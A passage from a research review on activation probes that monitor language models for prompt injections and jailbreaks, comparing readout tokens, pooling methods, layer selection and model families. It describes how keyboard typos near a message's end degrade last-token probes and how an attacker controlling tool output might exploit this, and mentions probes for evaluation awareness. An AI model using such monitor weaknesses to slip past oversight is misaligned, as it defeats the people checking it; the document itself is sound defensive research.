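Doda's alternative uses the whole sequence of activations. It first reduces each token's activation to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training activations vary most. It then uses two hidden Markov models, one fitted to harmful training prompts and the other to harmless ones. Each treats a prompt as a series of switches between two hidden states, and each state has its own typical range of activations. For a prompt of T tokens, the score is

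s = (log p_harmful − log p_harmless) / T

where each p is the probability density that one of the two models assigns to the sequence. A positive score means that the sequence fits the harmful training prompts better. Dividing by T keeps longer prompts from getting larger scores just because they have more tokens.

With a threshold chosen only on plain training prompts, this method flagged 97–98% of the jailbreaks. It caught 90–95% of those that the final-token probe had missed and flagged only 6–15% of XSTest prompts. But it isn't a linear probe, so its success doesn't show that the harmful request is linearly decodable.

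XSTest prompts also don't come in jailbreak templates, so the method might be responding to the role play and other framing instead of the request, even though its training data had no jailbreaks. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would show how much of the result depends on framing. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector, and suggests testing it on jailbreaks of controlled length and on attacks designed to evade it.

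### How a typo changes the readout

Small changes in the last few words can also make a final-token probe fail. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, replaced single letters with their neighbors on the keyboard in 100 ordinary prompts. They measured the angle between the original and altered activations in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the altered token, the angle averaged 43–56°, depending on the model and layer, while the length of the activation barely changed.

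Two activations of length R at an angle θ are 2R·sin(θ/2) apart. A 50° angle therefore moves the activation by about 85% of its length, and a 5° angle by about 9%. The change in the probe's score depends on how much of this movement is along the probe's weight vector.

Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, an article from the researchers' own company, notes that the change caused by the typo is larger than the 34.6° between unrelated prompts. But the two aren't directly comparable, because the 34.6° was measured at the token that ends the user's message, which is the same in every prompt, while the typo replaces the token being measured.

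About ten tokens after the typo, the change had fallen below 15% of its original size in every layer tested in Llama and in the deepest layers tested in the other two models. The table shows the remaining angle at the end-of-message token in Llama's last layer.

| Edit | Distance from the end-of-message token | Angle there |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong neighboring letter | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
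| Question mark changed to a period | 1 token | 7.9° |
| Question mark changed to a slash | 1 token | 26.4° |

The two punctuation changes have very different effects at the same distance, so distance isn't the only factor. These measurements also don't show that information about an injected instruction fades within ten tokens, because an instruction adds content that can affect the reply, while a typo usually leaves the meaning of the message unchanged.

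David and colleagues next trained a linear probe on Llama's activations at the end of the user's message, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets of injections, jailbreaks, other harmful requests and ordinary text. They then made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test prompt, several of them near the end. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe's detection rate fell 12.0 percentage points, from 97.4% to 85.4%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The detection rate of a small neural network at the same token fell 12.5 points, so the readout location is a more likely cause of the drop than the probe's simplicity.

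An attacker who controls the end of a tool output could exploit this weakness, because they control the text right before the reply marker. David and colleagues didn't test this case, but their results suggest that small changes to that text could lower an injection probe's score.

### Reading after a fixed suffix

David and colleagues moved the readout away from the typos by adding a 30-token suffix after the user's message. Zenity Labs gives the suffix's wording, which asks the model to reflect on the message and make sure its answer is complete and clear. The model processes the suffix in a separate system message, and the probe reads the activation at its end. The software then discards the suffix and continues from the original prompt, so it doesn't affect the reply.

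At the same false-positive rate, a new probe trained at this position detected 99.3% of malicious prompts without typos and 98.7% with them, a loss of only 0.6 points. Training the original probe on examples with typos reduced its loss to 3.7 points. The suffix added less than 4 milliseconds for a single prompt and 71–135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

Distance may not be the only reason the suffix helps. Putting it in a separate system message roughly halved the remaining change in angle, compared with putting the same text in the user's message. The suffix also asks the model to reflect on the message, which might change how the model processes the content. David and colleagues tested only this wording, so they can't separate the effect of its meaning from that of its length.

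The improvement was less clear on datasets absent from the training data. On the seven that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, reading later, with the suffix added, raised average detection without typos from 38.9% to 47.2%. But typos then lowered detection by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 without the suffix.

### Averages, maxima and learned attention

Instead of choosing one token, a probe can combine scores from many. Let s(j) = w·h(j) be the score at token j, leaving out the constant. Three common ways to combine n scores are

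mean = (1/n) · Σ s(j)

maximum = the largest s(j)

learned attention = Σ a(j) · s(j)

The weights a(j) sum to one. Each a(j) is proportional to exp(q·h(j)), where q is a second learned vector, so tokens whose activations have a larger dot product with q count more. The probe's attention is separate from the language model's own attention.

Suppose an injected sentence has 20 tokens that each score 4, and every other token scores −1. Learned attention gives each injected token 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. The combined scores for documents of different lengths are:

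| Method | 60 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| Learned attention | 3.93 | 2.76 | −0.98 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With a threshold of zero, the mean score is too low to detect the injected sentence in a document of 1,000 tokens. Learned attention still detects it at that length but fails in the longest document, where the ordinary tokens together have far more weight than the injected ones. The maximum score doesn't fall as the document gets longer, but a harmless document with one token that scored 4 would get the same score.

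Probes trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash show the same pattern. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested them on long prompts made by adding a lot of code to a short request. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. Their learned-attention and maximum probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, so they are not strictly linear.

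| Method | Trained on long prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | No | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned attention | No | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | No | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum over short windows | No | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned attention | Yes | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The methods perform fairly similarly on short attacks, but the mean and learned attention miss nearly all long ones unless the training data includes long prompts. The window method applies learned attention within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the request. One unusual token also has less influence than it would if the method took a simple maximum over tokens. The window method performs nearly as well as training on long prompts, which Kramár and colleagues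 found cost 22 times as much.

Part of the difference comes from thresholds. The researchers set them on short prompts and penalized false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A higher threshold for long prompts might therefore reduce the maximum probe's false alarms. A version of that probe with more heads flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts. The main comparison doesn't include a last-token probe, so it doesn't show whether the request could still be read from the last token of a very long prompt.

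### Do different readouts find the same direction?

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compares last-token and maximum readouts more directly. It covers 12 small models from four families, each in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and one edited to remove refusals. The task was to separate harmful from harmless requests, using 100 training examples of each.

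Unlike the maximum in Kramár and colleagues' probes, this one takes the largest value of each activation entry across the prompt's tokens, then scores the resulting vector. For example, two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (1, 5) give (3, 5), even though neither token has both values. Across all 12 models, this readout reached a mean AUROC of 0.982 and detected 79.7% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate.

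In the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer also tested the last token with and without the chat template. Without the template, the last token is the end of the request itself, and detection at a 1% false-positive rate was 69.3%. Detection was 81.3% using the maximum and 90.8% using the last token with the template. The template therefore raised last-token detection by more than 21 points. One likely reason is that every prompt then ends with the same token, at the point where the model has learned to begin its answer.

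In the same layer, the last-token and maximum readouts also produced directions that differed by about 73° on average across the four models when both used the chat template. Each direction still worked fairly well on the other readout, with a mean AUROC of 0.983 for the maximum direction on last-token activations and 0.940 for the reverse. Two directions can be far apart and still rank prompts similarly if harmful and harmless activations differ along both.

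To test how much the two readouts depend on the same direction, Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations and trained new probes. AUROC fell by 0.19–0.40 for the last-token readout but changed by at most 0.020 for the maximum readout. The maximum readout can therefore use information along other directions instead. This result doesn't establish whether the model represents harmful intent in two separate ways or whether the two readouts extract different parts of one representation.

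The results come from short, cleanly written English requests, in which the whole prompt is either harmful or harmless. In a bill containing an injected instruction, most of the text is harmless and the user's request is legitimate, so a readout that works well on those short requests may not be the best for injections.

### Pooling on injection benchmarks

David and colleagues compared injection detection across five kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, leaving one dataset out of training at a time. The table shows accuracy on two injection datasets, AgentDojo and BIPIA, when each was left out. BIPIA contains instructions embedded in emails, code and tables. The table also shows how much two kinds of typos reduced detection at a 1% false-positive rate, measured on data from sources seen in training.

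| Readout | Loss from typos near the end | Loss from typos in every second word | AgentDojo accuracy | BIPIA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 points | 6.9 points | 21.7% | 40.4% |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 points | 4.5 points | 53.2% | 55.5% |
| Small neural network, mean over all tokens | 0.3 points | 16.8 points | 84.0% | 32.9% |
| Learned attention | 0.5 points | 3.8 points | 77.5% | 36.7% |
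| Maximum | 0.5 points | 3.9 points | 28.4% | 58.5% |

Typos near the end barely affect any of the combined readouts, because many unaffected tokens also contribute to the score. When typos are spread throughout the message, the network that averages over all tokens does worst, while learned attention and the maximum can give less weight to misspelled words.

No readout does best on both injection datasets. The last-token probe does badly on both, but David and colleagues found that on InjecAgent it caught the most attacks of the five readouts, while the maximum caught the fewest. The probes read the user's turn rather than a live agent's tool output, so the ranking may not carry over to agents.

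These accuracies mostly measure how many attacks a probe flags at the default threshold, because 99% of the AgentDojo examples and 95% of the BIPIA examples are malicious. A probe that flagged everything would match those percentages. A low accuracy could also come from a badly placed threshold. Choosing a readout for injections would require repeating the comparison with clean twins and look-alikes included and the false-alarm rate held fixed.

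## At which layer is an injected instruction easiest to read?

A probe needs a layer as well as a token to read from. At the marker that opens the reply, Qwen3-8B has 36 layers that a probe could read. The layer with the highest published score varies by model, from one of the first to one of the last.

### What changes with depth

Before the first layer, the marker's vector is the same in every prompt, so a probe there could only score at chance. The first layer can bring only the embeddings of single words to the marker, so the result resembles a word count. A probe might detect that the prompt contains "ignore" or "transaction", but it could recover little about who should pay whom. Later layers can bring in activations that already combine several words. Near the end, training favors whatever helps predict the next word, because the model computes its next-word scores from the final activation.

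In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the wording remains in activations by training a linear probe at each layer to identify the token an activation belonged to. They studied Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models, which turn texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers and lowest across roughly the middle half of the network. It partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the end, so activations don't move steadily from wording to meaning.

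Meaning was also easiest to read outside the middle layers. On tasks such as classifying texts and retrieving documents, performance rose at first, dipped at about 40–60% of the model's depth and then recovered. The best layer was usually among the last few, but not always the final one. Clustering and reranking tasks didn't show the dip.

In another test, Rizwan and colleagues compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared many of its words but meant something else. For "the cat chased the dog", the distractor might be "the dog chased the cat". At the last token, the models' ability to separate paraphrases from distractors improved little through the middle layers and became more reliable only in later layers. Injection probes face a similar problem with look-alikes, which share most of their wording with real attacks.

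These results don't predict the best layer for detecting an injection, because both tests differ from an injection probe. The token probe reads each word at its own position, whereas an injection probe usually reads a marker that never changes. The distractor test compares distances between whole activations, while a trained probe can use only a few directions. But the results cast doubt on the idea that middle layers must be best because they represent meaning most clearly.

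### Where exposure is most readable

The table shows the layer at which the probes of Dong and colleagues reached their highest AUROC on new environments, attacks and system prompts.

| Model | Best layer | Share of depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 6% | 0.934 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 28% | 0.936 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7 of 24 | 29% | 0.979 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 of 78 | 49% | 0.948 |
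| GPT-oss-20B | 20 of 24 | 83% | 0.977 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 of 60 | 88% | 0.951 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | 94% | 0.976 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92 of 93 | 99% | 0.960 |

The figures come from the layer analysis in the paper's appendix. For Kimi-K3, the main text gives 0.977 instead.

The best layer may be only slightly better than the others. In Qwen3-8B, layers 12, 18 and 24 scored between 0.966 and 0.972 in a separate experiment with longer training, close to the 0.976 at layer 34. Even layer 4 reached 0.948. Combining three adjacent layers lowered the average over these four depths from 0.964 to 0.956.

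The location of the peak also depends on details of the experiment:

- In Qwen3.5-9B, the best layers at four consecutive tokens around the assistant marker were 7, 2, 14 and 7, with similar scores at each.
- The base version of that model, before post-training, peaked at layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.945. It read the conversations as plain text without template markers, so either the format or post-training could explain the difference.
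- In Qwen3-8B, the best layer moved from 34 to 11 when the label counted an injection anywhere earlier in the prompt, not just in the latest tool output.

In Qwen3.5-9B, layer 2 scored highest for one label, one prompt format and one readout token, so it is not a fixed place where the model represents injections.

### The bias from choosing on the test data

Dong and colleagues chose each layer by its score on the held-out data and then reported that same score, which tends to make the reported score too high. They present it as the strongest readable signal in each model, not as a test of a method for choosing layers.

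Suppose three layers all have a true AUROC of 0.94, but chance variation in the test data gives them measured scores of 0.93, 0.94 and 0.96. The best layer's reported score would be 0.96, but that layer would average 0.94 on new data. This bias grows with the number of layers. With 32 equally good layers and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest measured score would be about 0.02 too high on average. Kimi-K3 has 93 layers and Qwen3.5-2B has 24, so their best scores are inflated by different amounts.

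In practice, the layers' errors are correlated, because every layer is tested on the same examples and neighboring layers have similar activations. This makes the bias smaller. The test sets are also large, with about 23,000 to 43,000 moments per model, but they come from only 36 user tasks in two environments, banking and travel. A layer could do unusually well on those tasks and worse elsewhere, and more runs of the same tasks wouldn't reveal this.

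The bias matters less where many layers score about the same. In Qwen3-8B, layers 12, 18 and 24 came within about 0.01 of the reported best, though layer 4 was almost 0.03 below it. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average layer scored 0.72 to 0.84 on held-out data, depending on which token near the marker was used, compared with about 0.93 for the best layer. Someone choosing a layer without seeing the test scores could therefore do much worse than the published figure.

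### Layer curves against clean twins

Kale and Vishwanath measured how well probes at each layer ranked attacks above their clean twins in applications absent from training. The earliest layers generally transferred worst. Four of their six models also appear in the work of Dong and colleagues:

| Model | Best layer in the standard evaluation | Best layer against clean twins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | Middle |
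| GPT-oss-20B | 20 of 24 | Middle |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 of 60 | Middle |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | Early |

In the other two, both Nemotron models, the middle layer scored 0.04 below the best one.

For three models, the peak is therefore in the late layers in one study and in the middle layers in the other. This may be because late layers make conversation position easier to read, which helps in the standard evaluation but not against twins. But the studies also used different training environments and test attacks, and a peak on a nearly flat curve can move for minor reasons. Running both evaluations on the same probes would show how much of the shift comes from the twins.

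Kale and Vishwanath fixed each layer before looking at the test data, so their main results don't have the selection bias described above. But their rule favors the middle of the model, and for Qwen3.5-9B the layer it chose scored 0.08 below the best one. With matched negatives, the probe for this model had an AUROC of 0.84 against twins, the lowest of the six, so an early layer might have reached about 0.92.

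### Does an early peak mean surface cues?

Conversation position can't be the only cause of the early peak in Qwen3.5-9B. A probe that used only position would score at chance against clean twins. Early layers do best in this model even when position is matched, so they must contain something else that distinguishes attacks from twins.

That could still be a surface cue, such as length or wording. The text classifier described earlier separated these attacks from their twins using only counts of words and word pairs. Early layers could pass similar information to the marker, because attention has had few chances by then to combine words into larger meanings.

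Another explanation is that probes on the later layers of Qwen3.5-9B transfer poorly. Near the marker, probes averaged an AUROC of at least 0.975 across layers on the training data but much lower on new environments. Later layers may represent injections in a way that depends more on the application, which would give an early layer the best score even if it contained only simple cues. The base model's peak at layer 20 shows that probes on deeper layers of the same architecture can transfer well, at least in plain text.

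Testing probes at each layer against look-alikes would help decide between these explanations. If the early layers mainly reflect wording and format, an early probe should flag many look-alikes and miss attacks that make the same request in unfamiliar words. A probe at layer 20 might do better on both. If the early probe did just as well, surface cues would be a less likely explanation. Neither result would show at which layer the model uses the information. Finding that out requires experiments that change the activations.

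### How PIShield chooses its layer

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, describe a detector that reads the last prompt token's activation at what they call the injection-critical layer. To find this layer, they trained a logistic regression at every layer on 10,000 clean and 10,000 injected prompts, then chose the layer with the highest accuracy on a separate validation set. It was layer 14 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 16 of 28 for Qwen2-7B.

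At the chosen layers, the detector made few errors on five other datasets and eight kinds of attack, including some it had not seen in training. Across those two models and two larger Llama models, it flagged at most 3% of the clean prompts in any dataset and missed at most 2% of any kind of attack.

Zou and colleagues suspect that middle layers work best because early layers mostly represent syntax and individual tokens, while late layers specialize in predicting the next word. Rizwan and colleagues found a dip in the middle layers, which makes this explanation less certain. But their tasks measure the meaning of a text in general, and detecting an added instruction could be easier.

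The validation set also gives a weak basis for choosing between layers. It has 100 clean résumés and 100 that each have the sentence "Please output the candidate is qualified!" added. One error changes the accuracy by 0.5 percentage points. Even a layer that classified all 200 correctly could have a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same 80-layer architecture, but the procedure chose layer 20 for one and layer 34 for the other. Both had low error rates, so the choice may have made little difference.

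The test data is also limited because the attacks add a second task to the end of the user's data, while the clean prompts have no harmless text in its place. A layer could score well if any late request is easy to read from it, whether or not the request conflicts with the user's. Zou and colleagues therefore show that some middle layers separate these two kinds of prompt, but not that those layers are best for recognizing injections among ordinary instructions.

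### Does the choice transfer?

A layer can remain useful on new data even if a probe already trained there transfers poorly. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which studies injections that stay dormant until a trigger appears, tested PIShield's probe at layer 13 of Llama 3.1 8B. Without retraining, the probe caught 77.9% of dormant injections and the same share of ordinary ones. A logistic regression trained on the new data at the same layer reached an AUROC of 0.9996 on held-out examples.

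Layer 13 therefore contained enough information to separate the new attacks from clean text, but the original probe's weights or threshold didn't fit them well. Probes on neighboring layers might have done equally well after retraining, so this result doesn't show that layer 13 was better. The retrained probe also had an advantage because its training data came from the same source as the test data.

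The new probe did avoid one shortcut. Two text classifiers trained on the same data apparently learned to associate Wikipedia with attacks. They flagged 39% and 47% of clean Wikipedia text, while the probe flagged only 0.3%.

The layer number doesn't carry over to other models. When Gupta and Tembey adapted PIShield to a newer Qwen model and a Gemma model, they chose the layer again using 170 validation pairs per model, which gave layer 24 for Qwen and layer 20 for Gemma.

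### Why near-perfect validation scores don't help

Kale and Vishwanath chose layers using 20% of the training data, which they had set aside. Scores were close to 1.0 at most layers, so they took the layer closest to the middle among those within 0.005 of the best. This rule for near-ties largely determined the choice. Gupta and Tembey broke ties in accuracy by AUROC and then in favor of the earlier layer. If most layers had the same scores, Kale and Vishwanath's rule would pick a middle layer, while Gupta and Tembey's would pick an early one.

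Adding more validation data of the same kind would reduce the chance variation in the scores, but it wouldn't show which layer transfers to new applications, because the validation examples come from the same applications as the training data. In the standard evaluation, the validation negatives also differ from the attacks in position and length, so a layer can score almost perfectly if those differences are easy to read from it.

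The layer that scores best on familiar data can be far from the best layer for new data, as results from Dong and colleagues show. At the four tokens around the marker in Qwen3-8B, AUROC on the training data was highest at layers 4, 19, 4 and 4, respectively. On new environments, attacks and system prompts, it was highest at layers 24, 34, 33 and 31.

### A sound way to choose

A better procedure separates the data for training the probes, choosing the layer and measuring the final performance. With AgentDojo's four applications, it could work like this:

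1. Train a probe at every layer on two applications, with clean twins and look-alikes among the negatives.
2. Use a third application to compare the layers. Pair each attack with its clean twin and a look-alike at the same moment, and measure how many attacks each probe catches at a fixed false-alarm rate on those harmless cases.
3. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, because moments from the same task are too similar to count as independent. If several layers are too close to separate, use a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the middle of the longest run of good layers.
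4. Fix the layer, the readout token and the threshold, then test that one probe on the fourth application.

The third application has to cover every choice, not just the layer. Comparing four readout tokens at each of 32 layers gives 128 candidates, so the best score is more likely to be high by chance than with 32. After the final test, the researcher can still plot the other layers on the test data, but shouldn't replace the chosen layer.

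The result of a single split would depend heavily on which application was used for the test. There are 12 ways to split the four applications, with four choices for the test and then three for selecting the layer. Repeating the whole procedure for each split would show how much the chosen layer and the final score vary. The 12 results wouldn't be independent, because they would share data.

For a monitor that will run only in familiar applications, holding out tasks instead of whole applications is enough. The split should keep all attacks on the same user task together, because they can share a clean twin. Otherwise the same twin could appear in both the training and test data, and the probe could score higher by memorizing it.

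## How much do the results differ between model families?

Linear probes could detect injection exposure in all eight open-weight models that Dong and colleagues tested. The models come from five developers and range from 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 2.8 trillion. On new environments, attacks and system prompts, the best probe for each model reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, had the highest score, even though Kimi-K3 is more than a thousand times larger.

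Dong and colleagues compared these scores with those of random directions, which averaged 0.46 to 0.59. This is a weak baseline because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, and random sampling is equally likely to produce either one. Random directions therefore average about 0.5 even on data that is very easy to separate. The trained probes learned something from the labels, but a probe that had learned only conversation position would also beat this baseline.

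The eight scores are too close together to rank the models. They span 0.045, and both ends of the range belong to Qwen3.5 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B's AUROC varied by more than that, from 0.912 to 0.974, across 48 runs with different layers and optimizer settings. For Kimi-K3, training the probe for ten passes over the data instead of one lowered the score from 0.974 to 0.953 at the same layer. Dong and colleagues used the same settings for all eight models in the main comparison, but those settings may have suited some models better than others.

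### Larger differences against clean twins

Kale and Vishwanath tested six models from four families. The standard probes for all six scored at least 0.97 in the standard evaluation, but their scores against clean twins varied much more. In the table, "matched" probes are those trained with clean twins and look-alikes among the negatives, and 95% intervals are in parentheses.

| Model | Seen applications, standard | Seen applications, matched | New applications, standard | New applications, matched |
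|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 (0.88–0.98) | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) | 0.95 (0.93–0.98) | 0.99 (0.98–1.00) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.80 (0.72–0.89) | 0.98 (0.96–1.00) | 0.80 (0.74–0.87) | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.82 (0.75–0.90) | 0.97 (0.92–1.00) | 0.88 (0.84–0.94) | 0.89 (0.83–0.95) |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0.87 (0.80–0.95) | 0.98 (0.96–1.00) | 0.92 (0.88–0.97) | 0.89 (0.84–0.94) |
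| GPT-oss-20B | 0.95 (0.91–0.99) | 0.99 (0.98–1.00) | 0.98 (0.95–0.99) | 0.98 (0.97–1.00) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.87 (0.80–0.94) | 0.96 (0.91–1.00) | 0.87 (0.82–0.93) | 0.96 (0.94–0.98) |

In applications seen during training, matched training brings every model's score to at least 0.96. In new applications, it raises Gemma-4-31B from 0.87 to 0.96 but changes the other five models by at most 0.04, including a slight drop for the larger Nemotron. Training on three applications instead of two also changes no model's score by more than 0.04, so adding the third does little to close the gap between models.

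These differences matter more for a monitor than they appear to from the AUROCs. At a threshold where the matched probe flags 5% of clean twins in new applications, it catches 96% of attacks in Qwen3-8B, 91% in GPT-oss-20B and 82% in Gemma-4-31B. It catches 54% and 58% in the two Nemotron models, and 31% in Qwen3.5-9B.

The standard evaluation can rank models in the wrong order. In new applications, the standard probes for Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 and 0.97 in that evaluation, but 0.80 and 0.95 against clean twins.

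Model rankings can depend on the test for other kinds of probe too. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the probes worked best in Llama, then Gemma, then Qwen. On other datasets, the Llama probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label, while the Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than that guess on average.

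### What the family name explains

The two Qwen models differ from each other about as much as any two of the six models do. With standard probes in seen applications, their scores differ by 0.14, and the range across all six models is 0.15. With matched probes in new applications, the two Qwen models have the highest and lowest scores. Averaging by family hides this difference. With standard probes in seen applications, the Qwen models average 0.87, the Nemotron models average about 0.85, and Gemma-4-31B scores 0.87. GPT-oss-20B scores highest at 0.95, but that is only 0.01 above Qwen3-8B.

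Kale and Vishwanath calculated the intervals in the table by resampling user tasks and attacker tasks, so the intervals show how far one model's score might move on other tasks of the same kind. They don't show how much models within a family vary, and another model from the same developer could score well outside them.

Models with the same family name can also have different designs. Qwen2.5 is a conventional transformer, whereas Qwen3.5 uses hybrid blocks, as *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) points out. The two Nemotron models that Kale and Vishwanath studied combine attention with Mamba layers, a type of state-space layer, but another Nemotron model is built on Llama 3.3.

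### Architecture and size

Grouping the six models by architecture fits the results better than grouping them by name. Qwen3.5-9B and the two Nemotron models are hybrids, and the other three use attention in every layer. With matched probes in new applications, the hybrids score 0.84 to 0.89 and the others score 0.96 to 0.99. But two groups of three would separate completely by chance one time in ten, even if architecture had no effect. The hybrids also differ from the others in training data.

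Part of this gap comes from Kale and Vishwanath's middle-layer rule, which suited the three attention-only models but not the hybrids. At their best layers, the hybrids would have scored about 0.92 or 0.93, cutting the gap between the group averages from about 0.10 to 0.05. The best layers were chosen using the test data, so these scores are somewhat optimistic.

The hybrids do worse mainly on attacks that the agent ignored. On attacks that the agent carried out, the matched probes scored at least 0.96 in all six models. On ignored attacks, they scored 0.81 to 0.84 in the hybrids and 0.96 to 0.98 in the other three.

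The application could explain some of this. At a threshold that flags 1% of the new application's normal tool outputs, the matched probe for Qwen3.5-9B missed 99% of attacks in the office workspace, but at most 44% in any other application. In Dong and colleagues' runs with the same model, only 0.1% of workspace attacks succeeded, compared with 34.9% of banking attacks. Many of the ignored attacks are therefore probably workspace attacks, which may be harder to detect because of something about emails and calendars.

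In Hoang and colleagues' list of key-value pairs, the relevant pair's position was easier to read from the last token in hybrids than in transformers, so hybrids don't generally lose information about earlier text.

Model size has no clear effect. The two Nemotron models, with 9 and 30 billion parameters, both scored 0.89 with matched probes in new applications. In the standard evaluation, the Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 0.979, 0.934 and 0.936. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for truthfulness generalized in similar ways in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. But these comparisons don't always isolate size. For example, the larger Nemotron is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

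### A readout that fails in one model

A readout token that works in several models can fail in another. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested whether activations distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. The two prompts in each pair differ only in whether they suggest a real user or an evaluation. At each layer, the probe's direction was the average difference between the last-token activations of the two prompts in a pair. They tested the probe on 100 real user prompts and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty.

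The probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models tested. In Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B, it scored about 0.8 in the first few layers and stayed near chance after that. In the other five models, the signal peaked deeper in the network. These peaks range from the middle layers to the end according to one appendix, but are in the early to middle layers according to another.

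Heidari and colleagues then averaged the Nemotron probe's score over all tokens in the prompt. In the middle and late layers, the AUROC was about 0.3, so the probe usually ranked the two kinds of prompt in the wrong order. Reversing the sign of its scores would raise the AUROC to about 0.7. But the direction of the difference wasn't stable, so someone using the probe as a monitor wouldn't know in advance which sign to use. A threshold calibrated on two other benchmarks, of math problems and misleading questions, gave below-chance accuracy on MASK.

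The average covers every word in the prompt, and the user prompts differ from MASK in topic, style and length as well as purpose. One of these differences may explain the reversed ranking. Averaging therefore shows that the middle layers distinguish the two datasets, but not that they represent evaluation in a form a monitor could rely on.

This result doesn't mean that last-token injection probes fail in Nemotron models, because it concerns a different property and a different model design from those Kale and Vishwanath studied. In the Mamba hybrids they tested, standard probes at a template token scored 0.82 and 0.87 against clean twins.

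### Base and post-trained models

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and use tools. To test whether injections are already readable before post-training, Dong and colleagues replayed recorded agent conversations through the base versions of two models and trained new probes on the resulting activations. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.964 for Qwen3-8B and 0.945 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.976 and 0.934 for the post-trained versions.

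The signal is therefore present before post-training, and the small changes go in opposite directions. The switch from chat templates to plain text could have hidden or caused a difference. The scores also come from the standard evaluation, and a test against clean twins might show a larger effect from post-training.

Similar probe scores don't show that the direction stayed the same across versions of a model, because each version had its own probe. Heidari and colleagues compared the directions for evaluation awareness in two Olmo 3 models. The cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those of the later versions was 0.72 (an angle of about 44°) for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (about 34°) for the 32-billion-parameter model. The direction hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. The later versions' directions had cosine similarities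 of at least 0.998 with one another (angles below 4°).

A linear probe can still work after the direction separating its two classes rotates. If the classes now differ along a direction 44° from the old one, the old probe still captures 72% of the distance between them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied safety probes from base models, unchanged, to successors that developers had trained further on another model's outputs. The probes transferred even though the best direction had rotated.

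### Chat templates

Each post-trained model uses its own chat template, so a difference in results between models could come from the template. Kale and Vishwanath aligned the readout position across templates, but they couldn't make the tokens identical.

Even within Qwen3.5-9B, the choice of template token affects the results, though much less at the best layer. Running the same post-trained model with its own template and with plain text, and training new probes for each, would show how much the format matters.

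### Reading other models' transcripts

Dong and colleagues also tested their Qwen3-8B probe on conversations that other models had produced. Qwen3-8B processed each transcript as text, and the probe scored the resulting activations. The probe performed about as well as the probes for the models that had produced the transcripts. A small open model might therefore be able to monitor a closed model whose activations outsiders can't access.

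This result shows that the transcripts share cues that Qwen3-8B can detect. These include the injected text, but also the step number and the length of the tool output, since all the agents work on the same AgentDojo tasks. The result doesn't show that different models represent injections along the same direction, because the probe only receives activations from Qwen3-8B.

Testing whether models share directions requires applying one model's probe to another model's activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. On trivia tasks, the transferred probes averaged an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.966 for probes tested on the model they were trained on.

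Two models can represent the same distinction in different coordinates. Suppose the first model represents injected text as (1, 0) and clean text as (0, 1), while the second does the reverse. A probe with weights (1, −1) scores injected text above clean text in the first model and below it in the second.

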